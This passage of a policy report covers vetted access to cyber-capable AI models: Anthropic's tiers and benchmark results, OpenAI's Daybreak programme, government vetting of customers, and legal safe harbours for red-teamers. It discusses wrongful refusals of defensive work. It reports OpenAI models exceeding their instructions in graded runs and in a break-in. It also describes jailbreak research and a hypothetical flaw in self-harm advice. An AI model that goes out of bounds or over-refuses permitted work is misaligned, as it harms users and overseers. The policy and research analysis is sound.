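### A university group

A university can apply as an organisation, and its security team is an obvious candidate for Defense Access. A research group that wants Red Team Access fits less clearly, because the published criteria cover in-house red teams, testing firms and government red teams but have no category for academics.

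The closest fit is an in-house red team. The group would have to name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test beforehand. Academics have one advantage, because published research or conference talks count as evidence of the team's work.

The group must also prove that its organisation has a security programme. Acceptable evidence includes a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers how an organisation manages information security, or a scheme that pays for reported flaws and has run for at least 12 months. A university may have neither. Even if it has one, the group would need background checks and university-controlled devices for every member, including students. A group that cannot meet these conditions would be limited to Defense Access.

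### Research on the AI models themselves

The CVP is meant for people who use Claude to secure other systems. Anthropic's lists of permitted work do not mention research on the safety of AI models. In June Anthropic named "safety testers" among its priorities for expanding Glasswing, but the October criteria have no category for them either.

Whether a particular study qualifies therefore depends on what it tests:

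- A startup that searches its shop chatbot for leaks is testing its own software. This probably counts as internal use, as long as the work fits the startup's tier.
- A university group might want to measure how often Claude leaves the permitted targets during a practice attack. The group owns the test range and can authorise the attack, so the work resembles red-teaming, but its real subject is Claude. The published rules do not settle this case.
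- A biologist might want to test whether Claude withholds dangerous laboratory advice. The CVP would not help, because it changes only the cyber safeguards.

A group in an unclear position should describe the model research explicitly in its application. Approval under the old scheme covered only the uses the applicant had described, so a vague description could leave the group without permission for its planned study.

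### What CyScenarioBench measured

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multistage cyberattack. The benchmark comes from Irregular, whose test environments featured in several of the summer's incidents. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* says existing benchmarks test isolated tasks and so miss much of what makes a real attack difficult. Irregular is especially interested in whether models help people with little skill.

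Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security reports these results:

| Access | Trials | Blocked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 50 | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 50 | 0 | 34 |

The model succeeded 67.6% of the time without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The Red Team rate was nearly the same, at 68%. ETV Bharat reports that the results make Anthropic confident it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders.

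The results are good evidence that the safeguards distinguish between tiers. Defense Access reduced the success rate on work it does not permit from 68% to 8%. But every trial that was not blocked succeeded, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success. The actual chance may differ because some challenges may be much easier to get through than others, and repeated blocks might alert Anthropic's monitors before the tenth attempt.

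The test also had only ten distinct challenges, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate could be as high as 26%, rather than the roughly 6% that no successes in 50 independent trials would give. The published results do not include attempts by a skilled person to reword the blocked requests.

In the benchmark, the safeguards did not interfere with any attack under Red Team Access, so preventing misuse depends heavily on vetting. A malicious organisation that gained this access could use nearly the full ability of the model until Anthropic noticed. The benchmark cannot measure how likely such an organisation is to pass the vetting.

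It also doesn't show whether honest users can do their work. All the challenges are attacks, so a model that refused every request would get the same perfect score as the public version. To measure the effect on honest users, Anthropic would have to run legitimate tasks, such as analysing malware after a break-in, and count how many its safeguards wrongly stopped. Anthropic warns that the safeguards may block some permitted work even for approved users.

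Individual complaints suggest that wrongful blocks are a real problem but don't show how common they are. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a block in April after a question about settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes one during analysis of a computer worm, which is ordinary defensive work. Both cases predate the October tiers. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* notes that the benchmark result comes from Anthropic's own evaluation, not an independent audit.

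### How strict should the check be?

The following figures are invented. Suppose 10,000 people or organisations apply, of whom 9,900 are honest and 100 are malicious. Anthropic can choose between two checks:

| | Applicants | Admitted by the lenient check | Admitted by the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,900 | 9,405 (95%) | 5,940 (60%) |
| Malicious | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |

The strict check keeps out four more malicious applicants and 3,465 more honest ones. Let *H* be the average benefit of admitting an honest applicant and *M* the average harm from admitting a malicious one. The lenient check is better if

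3,465 × *H* > 4 × *M*, which means *M* < 866 × *H*

If an honest member prevents $1,000 of damage on average, the lenient check is better unless a malicious member causes more than about $866,000. Choosing between the checks therefore requires estimates of both amounts as well as the percentages.

The number of malicious applicants also affects the answer. If 10 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious instead of 100, the strict check would turn away about 8,700 additional honest applicants for each additional malicious one. Anthropic would therefore need to estimate how many attackers apply, and a stricter check may discourage some of them from applying.

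Only the extra harm and benefit from access count, so refusing an attacker who could do the same damage with an open-weight model prevents no harm. An honest applicant Anthropic refuses may also have an alternative, such as a lower tier or a rival's model. Monitoring reduces the harm further. If Anthropic could detect malicious members early enough to prevent three quarters of the damage, the threshold would rise from 866 × *H* to 3,465 × *H*.

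An average can also hide which attackers get through. The five who pass the lenient check might be four amateurs and one state-backed group with a real company and several CVE credits. If the strict check stops the amateurs and admits the group, it prevents little of the harm. The honest applicants it turns away are likely to be new firms, individuals and people in countries where Anthropic finds identities hard to confirm.

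Tiers reduce the tension between strict vetting and open access, because Anthropic can use a light check for Defense Access and a strict one for more dangerous work. An organisation that qualifies only for the lower tier gets it while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. A wrongful refusal then blocks only the applicant's offensive work. This is a small loss for a hospital's security team, but such work may be most of a penetration-testing startup's business.

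### Evidence on the benefits

Glasswing offers some evidence about *H*, the benefit of admitting an honest user. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them have been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times greater.

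These large numbers are weak evidence about small testers. According to ETV Bharat, the figures come from 33 reports, an average of about 3,900 vulnerabilities per report if nearly all came from partners. Anthropic chose those partners because they maintain critical software. A five-person firm with a small product will have far fewer flaws to find.

Finding a flaw also does not help until someone fixes it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws found. The real proportion is probably higher, since fewer than half of the organisations said how many they had fixed. For open-source software, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities, or 6%. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that the project had not yet reduced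 cyber risk enough.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the claims. VulnCheck, a security vendor, reviewed Glasswing's results after five months and found that Anthropic had published only a small fraction of the findings and that the published data contained many discrepancies. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

If repairs are the bottleneck, an extra user who only reports flaws may mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue. One who also writes and tests patches helps more. Anthropic could therefore ask applicants what they will do with the flaws they find, as well as whether they are skilled and trustworthy.

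### Acceptance and error rates

Anthropic's published rules do not give the number of applicants, the share accepted or the number of members removed for misuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CVP resembles the lenient check or the strict one. This matters because, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues, AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A startup that Anthropic refuses may have to compete with a firm it accepted. OpenAI's similar scheme gives some applicants a second chance, but there too a developer makes the decision.

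A refusal alone is weak evidence that an applicant is dangerous. In the invented example, the lenient check refuses 590 applicants, of whom 495 (84%) are honest, and the strict check refuses 4,059, of whom 98% are honest. These shares are high because far more honest applicants than dangerous ones apply.

Anthropic could estimate both kinds of error without revealing how it detects fraud. To find wrongful refusals, it could have an outside reviewer thoroughly investigate a random sample of rejected applications. To find wrongful approvals, it could hire people to submit applications from invented companies and count how many pass. About 100 such applications would roughly show whether the check admits 5% or 30% of impostors, but telling 5% from 1% with any confidence would take several hundred.

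## OpenAI's Daybreak program and the US government's approval of users

Like Anthropic, OpenAI checks security testers before it loosens a model's safeguards for them. In the summer of 2026, the US government also helped decide who could use OpenAI's newest model, so some customers needed approval from both the company and the government.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched a pilot scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the scheme with an ambiguous request, "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send it to repair the code and a thief might send it to exploit code he had stolen, so a filter that blocks it stops both. OpenAI therefore decided to check the person as well as the request. Individuals who proved their identity were refused less often. The software developer Willison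 (2026) describes the proof as a photo of a government ID. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.

Over the following nine months OpenAI released four models with weaker safeguards against hacking requests.

| Date in 2026 | Model | First open to |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
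| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved members of Daybreak Red |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers in Daybreak Red |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three levels of access handle a request for a program that demonstrates a published flaw in web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, though it may offer a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit and a practice server to test it on, but will not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber also builds the tool for the live attack.

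On 10 August OpenAI turned these levels into two tiers called Daybreak, a name it also uses for its other security products. *Daybreak Blue* gives defenders general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen requests for signs of hacking. *Daybreak Red* gives testers specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse fewer requests. Applicants for either tier must prove their identity and promise to do only authorised work. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key. The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI closely monitors what organisations in the Red tier do.

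By the end of November a member's access depended on the model as well as the tier, according to OpenAI's help page.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Normal safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
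| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Separate approval needed |

A firm with only Blue therefore gets no benefit from its approval when it uses the newest general models. Blue will lose value with each release unless OpenAI extends it to those models.

GPT-6 Cyber has the tightest rules. OpenAI gave it to selected Red customers first and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the early users. On 30 November, Red customers still needed separate approval to use it.

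### "Who gets to defend themselves"

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". By November, OpenAI was making very similar decisions. It reviews each request and considers, among other factors, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A large security vendor can show this far more easily than a three-person firm can. A commercial contract does not guarantee access.

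The change is smaller than the quotation suggests. In context, OpenAI was arguing for automated checks with objective criteria instead of case-by-case manual decisions. In the same announcement, it reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users and warned that permissive models would need tighter controls. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stated that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Individuals can still apply for Blue.

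OpenAI has moved further from its April principle on offensive work. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals. By the end of November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some may have access as an exception. It is also unclear whether a university group qualifies, since OpenAI offers Red only to "business and enterprise organizations".

OpenAI gives three main reasons for the limits. The first is that its models have become more capable. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cyber ability and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the top level of its risk scale. The second is misuse. OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts to use its models to cause harm.

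The third reason is that a model with weaker safeguards may exceed its instructions even when the user is honest, as OpenAI's own models did in the Hugging Face break-in. Without the safety instructions OpenAI normally supplies, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. If these figures, which are OpenAI's own, hold up outside its tests, the third reason is much weaker for the newer model, and the case for keeping small testers away from it rests mainly on the other two.

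### What the August percentages measure

When it introduced the two tiers, OpenAI published the share of sensitive requests that each model answered:

| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) defines the requests as involving "exploit-chain development, authentication bypass, privilege escalation, and other advanced cybersecurity scenarios". An exploit chain combines several flaws into one attack, and privilege escalation means gaining more control over a system than its owner allowed. The test therefore covers work that OpenAI intends for Red. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* instead describes the usual requests of defenders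 who analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. If that were correct, Blue would be almost useless. The test measures how often a model responds, not whether the response works.

OpenAI does not give the number of requests. If there were 400, Blue would have answered eight and the ordinary version six. Blue removes the outside filters, so the difference shows that the filters alone were stopping very few requests. The model itself refuses the other 98% because OpenAI trained it to.

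Suppose a tester with Blue finds what looks like a flaw in a client's login page. The model can help locate the faulty code and check a repair. If the client doubts that the flaw matters, the most convincing reply is to get past the login, but the model nearly always refuses such requests. The tester can write the exploit by hand, switch to another model or report the flaw as unproven. If the client then leaves an exploitable flaw unrepaired, the refusal has contributed to a false negative.

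OpenAI's other tests had mixed results, so it is clearer that Blue testers lack permission than that they lack ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding new flaws in open-source software and at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym. Sol did better on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, which OpenAI says is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter reports. With Blue access, Sol also came first on ExploitBench, in which an agent has 300 turns to develop a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. Sol evidently does not refuse all exploit work with that access, so the 2.0% probably depends on which requests OpenAI chose and how it worded them.

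Like Anthropic's benchmark, the test contains no ordinary defensive tasks, so a hospital's security team cannot use the four percentages to predict how often Blue would interrupt its work.

### Sixteen firms between the model and the client

An organisation without its own access to OpenAI's models can hire a security vendor that has it. In June, OpenAI started the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets security vendors use its models in what they sell. Approved organisations had previously used the models mostly for their own security, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

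OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names sixteen partners. Nine provide services: Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, KPMG, PwC, NCC Group and SpecterOps. The other seven are technology companies: Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos, Akamai, Fortinet and Cloudflare. A partner can get Blue or Red, depending on the work. The partner agrees on the limits of the test with the client, runs the model and reviews its findings. The client gets the findings and perhaps help with repairs, but the partner cannot hand over the model.

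Working through a partner benefits a startup that only wants to secure its product, because the startup does not have to pass OpenAI's review, meet the account rules or employ somebody who can tell a serious flaw from a false alarm. If the partner has Red, the startup also gets exploit work that it could not do with Blue.

But the startup cannot change a prompt, follow up a suspicion or repeat the test after every new version of its software unless it pays the partner again. It must also show a large outside company how its systems work. If the partner reports no problems, the startup has to trust that the partner tried hard enough. The startup should therefore ask for the list of attacks, the version of the model and the access tier, since the model may have refused many requests from a partner that used Blue.

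A startup that sells security testing is in a worse position, because some of the partners are its competitors. The technology chief of SpecterOps says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published this as a testimonial, so it is not a fair sample of results. Even so, a startup that spends a week on a problem that a partner solves in a day will struggle to match the partner's price.

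The startup can apply for Red as an organisation, but the rules for client work are hard to interpret. OpenAI lets members test other people's systems with explicit authorisation, but it also restricts Daybreak to "approved internal use" and forbids its use for customers or in "customer-facing workflows". It is unclear whether these rules allow a tester to type every prompt and give the client only a written report, so the tester should ask OpenAI before signing a contract. A startup may not build the model into a product or resell access to it unless it becomes a partner.

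Firms apply through a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose workflows are "a good fit". This gives OpenAI wide discretion over who competes with the sixteen partners. A startup that is not accepted could still resell a partner's service or use an open-weight model. It could also advertise its independence from OpenAI, which might appeal to clients who want OpenAI's products tested.

### Complaints about refusals and stored data

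Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some security researchers told OpenAI that they ran into persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, and the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% suggests that it succeeded. But only Red members can use the new model.

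The complaint about Blue is harder to answer. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's general advice is that teams with authorised offensive work can apply for Red, and that members should contact support with the details when a model blocks a clearly defensive request. Independent researchers can only contact support, which is slow in the middle of an investigation.

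Approval alone does not loosen the model's restrictions. An administrator must also enable Daybreak, and users of OpenAI's coding app must turn on a setting that is off by default. Approved testers who leave it off get the same refusals as everyone else, so some complaints may come from people who did not know about the setting.

A tester's prompts may contain a client's source code and details of unfixed flaws, so a cautious client may insist on *zero data retention*, meaning that OpenAI does not keep the prompts and answers. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit this arrangement for permissive models, because it cannot see how people use a model if it keeps no record of their prompts. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, and a customer who has that arrangement must set up an additional safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

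OpenAI has also told customers that they can still opt out of having their use of Daybreak train its models, The Vanguard USA reports, citing CyberScoop. Opting out does not help a client who objects to OpenAI storing the material at all. Someone who stole the records could learn about unpatched flaws even if OpenAI had never trained a model on them.

### The government approves customers

In April the US government seemed to be mainly a customer. OpenAI showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 security specialists from federal agencies, and Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones.

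That changed in June. President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for checking the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order describes developers' participation as voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was temporarily limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the administration's request. The administration had approved these customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

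The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. The department then cleared the model for wide release, Stan (2026) reported on 8 July in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The public launch was due the next day, 13 days after the restricted launch.

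Nine days after the clearance, CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic now needed government approval for their Daybreak and Project Glasswing partner lists, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The companies had previously chosen the members themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises CNBC's report.

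The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The executive order does not oblige developers to join, but they might still be afraid to refuse. Earlier in June, two weeks before OpenAI limited its own release, the Commerce Department barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. After that, a request from the same administration would have been hard for OpenAI to turn down, although no published evidence shows that anybody threatened the company.

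The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme whose members get the most advanced models before the public does, and reports that companies could not work out the criteria for joining. A company that the government leaves out cannot tell whether the reason is its size, its owners, its country or an oversight, whereas an applicant who fails Anthropic's one-year rule knows what to wait for.

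One argument for government involvement is that officials may know things about an applicant that a developer cannot find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. Another is that officials can consider the risk to the whole country, while a developer has a commercial interest in adding customers. Both are reasons for a security check with published criteria and a deadline, but not for criteria that are unclear to honest applicants.

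Experts also dispute the evidence behind the June restrictions. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on one of the withdrawn Anthropic models. The Los Angeles Times reports that he found no risks beyond those other public models already pose. If he is right, the withdrawal kept defenders from using the model but left attackers able to do the same harm with other public models.

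By the end of November anyone could use GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards. OpenAI's help page described Daybreak approval as the company's own decision and did not list government consent among the conditions. The government may still have had a role in December, because OpenAI could submit its partner list for approval without telling applicants. Neither the White House nor OpenAI has published rules that would show whether it did.

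### Small and foreign applicants

The June restriction probably did little harm to most small firms. They waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is short compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. Regular early access would matter more, because if the same trusted partners receive every new model a few weeks before everyone else, they can repeatedly be first to search their products and their clients' systems for vulnerabilities, and a small competitor can't catch up by working faster.

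Large companies also find it easier to deal with both OpenAI and the government. A consultancy with an office in Washington can ask officials what they want, while a startup may not know whom to contact. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services with few resources, but applicants still need both approvals.

Foreign applicants face the further risk of suddenly losing access because of their nationality, even if they have passed every check. The June order against Anthropic's models applied to foreign nationals, according to the Los Angeles Times, so it could have affected a foreign student at an American university as well as a company abroad. The government lifted the restrictions on one of the models, Fable 5, around the beginning of July.

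OpenAI's rules do not exclude foreign companies. Capgemini is French and NCC Group is British, and OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes allies (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on its cyber model in April. But Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists GPT-5.6-Cyber only in its Ohio region, so a German firm whose client requires all data to stay in the EU could not use the model through AWS for that work, even with OpenAI's approval.

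Such a firm has a strong reason to keep an open-weight model ready, because neither OpenAI nor the US government can switch off a copy that the firm already has. The Hindustan Times notes that Chinese developers are using the US restrictions to win customers, and mentions GLM-5.2 as an example.

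## Legal protection for independent testers

A tester who wants a permissive model has to satisfy its developer and sometimes the government. Many independent testers only want to examine a chatbot that millions of people already use, through an ordinary account, and publish what they find. Even this can break the developer's terms of service, and the developer may close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to do either to good-faith researchers.

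### The problem in 2024

A red-teamer tests whether a chatbot will produce harmful content by asking for it, which the terms of service usually forbid. Longpre and 22 co-authors, most of them academics, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of public-interest researchers. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly closed the accounts of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the co-authors, who had shown that its image generator plagiarised other people's work, and it did not refund his subscriptions. Such losses soon reach hundreds of dollars.

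Some developers ran access programmes for researchers but chose the members themselves. Rejected applicants often heard nothing, and many researchers believed that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. Fear of a ban also led some researchers to study mild attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images. Others told only close contacts what they had found.

These observations come from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues, who had an interest in the outcome. The sample also leaves out anyone who gave up before starting, and nobody knows how many studies the terms of service prevented. Much red-teaming research appeared despite those terms, and OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reply that much of this research came from laboratories with direct connections to the companies.

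Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven companies. The table shows the position in early 2024.

| Company | Protection for outside testers | Appeal after a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws in Llama 2, with Meta as sole judge | None found |
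| Cohere | Permission to attack the model if the tester reports the results, but no explicit legal promise | None found |
| Google | None credited, though it paid for reports of security flaws | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

OpenAI added model safety to its policy in response to a draft of the proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting it, according to Stanford HAI.

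### Two promises and the duties attached

The *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and would not bring claims under the copyright law that protects digital locks. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

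The *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers, offer an independent review of research proposals, and hear appeals against suspensions. It would restore accounts closed by mistake and could not block a study to avoid embarrassing results.

Both promises cover research into any behaviour that the developer's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous advice. In return, researchers must:

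- test only the systems that the developer has declared in scope
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publication would break the law
- avoid violating users' privacy, disrupting services, destroying data or making the product worse for its users
- stop if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

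Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the developer not be the only judge of good faith. Otherwise, a company that dislikes a finding could decide that the researcher acted in bad faith, and its promise would offer little protection.

### One researcher, three outcomes

Suppose a doctoral student called Lena studies how chatbots respond to people with eating disorders. One popular chatbot answers safely in English, but when she writes in Welsh it sometimes explains how to hide the illness from a doctor. Lena plans to send 400 messages from invented patients to measure how often this happens. The developer's terms forbid requests for content that promotes self-harm.

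*Without protection*, the developer's monitoring software flags Lena's messages and closes her account after 60 of them. She needed that account for the rest of her thesis. Opening another might break the terms again, and her university's lawyers warn that the developer could sue. She tells two colleagues about the flaw and changes her topic. The developer never hears about it, and Welsh speakers continue to get the advice.

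*With only the legal safe harbour*, Lena loses her account in the same way but can safely report the results she has. Six of her 60 messages (10%) produced harmful advice, but with so few messages the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. She sends the developer a report, waits 90 days and publishes. The developer announces a fix, which she can't check because she has no account.

*With both*, Lena registers the study in advance, giving her university, account, topic and dates. When the software flags her messages, the developer's staff find the registration and let her continue. She finishes all 400, and 40 of them produce harmful advice, which narrows the range to about 7–13%. She reports the flaw, repeats the test after the repair and publishes both results. If the developer suspends her anyway, she can appeal.

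The legal promise would therefore get the flaw reported, but Lena needs the account to measure it properly and to check the repair.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

Conventional security researchers in the US already have some protection from prosecution. In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Researchers must be working solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort the owner, even if they call it research.

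It is unclear whether Lena's study would qualify. The chatbot gave bad medical advice, but nobody broke into anything, so a prosecutor might not consider this a security flaw. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, had asked the department how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in January 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", as reported in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Tests for bias or harmful advice are the most likely to fall outside the policy. A test that tricks an AI agent into leaking another user's files fits the definition much better.

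Lena may get more help from another part of the policy, under which violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. A researcher who sends forbidden prompts from her own account is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted under the CFAA, whether or not her work counts as security research. Her position would be less certain if the developer had banned her and she came back under another name, because the policy still allows charges against people who have no authorisation at all.

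The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department could change it without a vote in Congress. It also does not affect civil lawsuits under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a developer could still sue.

### The failed request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and security researchers already have one. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss requested another for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (HPC, which campaigns for legal protection for security research) and a group of academics wanted it to cover harmful outputs more generally. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that the lack of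 protection like that for security research was probably deterring people.

The request had support inside the government. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of the research, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration backed an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Groups that protect films and discs objected that the wording could extend to DVD players and televisions containing AI. In October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the request, and the Library of Congress accepted her advice, according to Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*.

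Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She refused because she did not think Section 1201 was what stood in its way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) considers three things that researchers feared might count as breaking a digital lock:

- **Opening a new account after a ban.** The researcher still logs in with a valid password, and most district courts have held that this does not break a lock.
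- **Avoiding limits on the number of requests.** Researchers usually do this by slowing down, which is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
- **Writing jailbreak prompts.** The system appears to process a jailbreak like any other prompt, so the researcher has not disabled anything.

The refusal gave researchers some reassurance because it suggests that ordinary jailbreaking does not violate Section 1201. But the agency based its view on limited evidence, and a court could disagree. Hacking into a login system could still be illegal. The Office also made clear that it was not endorsing violations of the terms of service by researchers.

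For Perlmutter, the real obstacle was the developers' control over accounts. She cited Longpre and colleagues, who themselves said that legal safe harbours do not prevent suspensions. Her best example was a study of jailbreaks that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. Southen's case also fits her view. He opened two more accounts and finished his project, and the U.S. Copyright Office found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him under Section 1201. The published cases are better evidence of harm from bans than from lawsuits, although a researcher who dropped a project on a lawyer's advice would leave no case to publish.

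Perlmutter suggested that Congress might want to act. Klyman and colleagues had already asked it to extend a proposed safe harbour for social media research to generative AI. They reported that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government required them to.

### Where to send the report

A safe harbour obliges Lena to report the flaw, but she may not know where. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a more uniform way of reporting AI flaws, with a definition that includes safety problems as well as security ones. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed with a free reporting form and a survey of 12 existing systems.

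The survey found that many AI researchers did not know which reporting systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. It also found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. If the Welsh prompts work on chatbots from three companies, Lena may have to fill in three different forms.

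FLARE-AI, a form for reporting flaws, has six required questions and can send one report to several developers and public databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so the system does not keep reports.

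The form gives testers no legal protection. Without a safe harbour, a signed report may also be an admission that the tester broke the terms of service, which is probably one reason anonymity matters.

### HackerOne's framework and the companies that have adopted it

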